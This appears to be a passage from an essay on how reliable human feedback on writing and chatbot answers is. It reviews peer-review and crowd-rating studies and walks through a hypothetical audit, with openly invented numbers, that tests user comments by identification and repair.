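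In *Assessor writing performance on peer feedback*, Wu and Schunn studied 234 American high school students in an advanced writing course. After a lesson on reviewing, each student used a detailed rubric to comment on four classmates' essays. Trained coders then checked the 2,153 comments on the seven most common topics, such as an unclear thesis. Of these comments, 1,921 (89%) named a problem that the essay actually had.

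The students were therefore mostly right about what was wrong, contrary to Gaiman's rule. But the coders counted a problem whenever an essay was less than fully competent on a topic, and the average essay was only middling, so a student who complained at random would often have been right. The 89% needs the same kind of correction for lucky guesses as the results of the wine and face experiments. The figure also leaves out problems that nobody mentioned. Wu and Schunn cite earlier research in which students rarely commented on the problems that most of their classmates' essays had.

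Better writers were no more likely to name problems correctly, but they gave more useful advice. Students who were competent on a topic had more than twice the odds of giving advice on it that would improve the essay. Weaker writers rarely gave wrong advice, but more of their advice would have made no difference. Wu and Schunn suggest that the rubric and the lesson made up for weak writing skills when students looked for problems. Every student had both, so the study can't show how much they contributed.

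Other evidence contradicts the first half of Gaiman's rule. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most factual errors, and OpenAI's contractors, working alone, missed most planted faults. People notice faults whose effects they can see, such as an answer that ignores the question, but miss a false date that looks like any other date. They also diagnose faults better when the faults are visible and when they can choose from a list of possible problems.

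A developer can ask an untrained rater to mark where they became confused, lost trust or wanted something else, and to say what they had expected. The form should include an option for "something is missing", because a rater can't highlight an omission. Someone else can then look for the cause. A fact-checker can check the dates in the marked passage, a programmer can run the code, and a model can propose several diagnoses. Unmarked answers still need separate checks for errors that ordinary readers can't see.

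Ling and Fidler split the work in a similar way. One group of workers only rated the captions, and another group then described the mistakes in those rated faulty. Some of the second group found no mistakes, which revealed likely false alarms before the feedback was used for training. In *Digital Socrates*, GPT-4 wrote the critiques, crowd workers rated them and categorized their flaws, and two of the researchers rewrote the bad ones. Neither study compared its arrangement with having one person do everything. Using a model to diagnose faults also brings back the risk of convincing but imaginary ones, so someone still has to check the diagnosis.

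### An audit of 200 comments

A developer could run such a test on a sample of comments before training on the rest. In a hypothetical audit with invented numbers, the developer sorts 200 user comments on chatbot answers into 60 general ones ("could be clearer"), 80 complaints about length, and 60 that name a specific error or a missed instruction.

The audit begins with an identification test. For each comment, a reader sees two answers to the same question and tries to pick the one the comment describes. The developer first removes quotations from the comments, since a quoted phrase would reveal which answer the comment is about.

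Next, an editor repairs only the fault named in the comment. If the comment is "too wordy", the editor shortens the answer but doesn't correct any wrong dates. Another editor, who hasn't seen the comment, makes a control repair by changing about the same number of words to improve something else. The control matters because people often prefer a revised text whatever prompted the revision, as Scheurer and colleagues' evaluators did.

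Fresh raters then choose between the original and one of the repaired versions, without knowing which is which. They also see a reliable source for any disputed fact, since otherwise they might not notice that a date had been corrected. Suppose these are the results:

| Comments | Reader picked the right answer | k | Raters preferred the named repair | Raters preferred the control repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
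| General (60) | 33 (55%) | 0.10 | 33 (55%) | 32 (53%) |
| Length (80) | 68 (85%) | 0.70 | 44 (55%) | 42 (53%) |
| Specific error (60) | 48 (80%) | 0.60 | 45 (75%) | 31 (52%) |

The general comments are vague. Readers can barely tell which answer they describe, and acting on them helps no more than an unrelated edit.

The complaints about length are mostly misdirected. Readers easily match them to the right answers because those answers really are long, but shortening the answers helps little more than the control repair. The users may have been unhappy about something else, as the reader of the treaty answer was. The developer would have misjudged these comments with either test alone, because they look like the best of the three groups on the identification test but as uninformative as the general comments on the repair test.

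The comments about specific errors do well on both tests, so many of them are probably accurate. To estimate how many, the developer can plant known faults in other answers, correct them, and see how often raters prefer the corrected version. If they do so 90% of the time, and choose a control repair 52% of the time, the share of comments that name a real fault is about

(0.75 − 0.52) / (0.90 − 0.52) = 0.61

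or 36 of the 60. This assumes that the planted faults matter to raters about as much as the real ones. The same calculation gives about 7% for the complaints about length.

A group of comments can also fail the identification test because the readers lack the knowledge to use them, even though the comments lead to successful repairs. The developer should then keep the comments and find better-informed readers.

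These samples are small. For specific errors, the named repair led the control by 23 percentage points (95% interval roughly 7 to 40). For length, the interval runs from 13 points behind to 18 points ahead, so the developer would need several hundred more comments before dismissing complaints about length altogether. Because each comment had only one reader and one pair of choices, the audit describes groups of comments and can't show which individual comments are right.

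Still, the developer could already treat the three groups differently. It could check the comments about specific errors with a fact-checker or a test before using them in training. It could still treat the complaints about length as signs of dissatisfaction and have someone else work out the cause.
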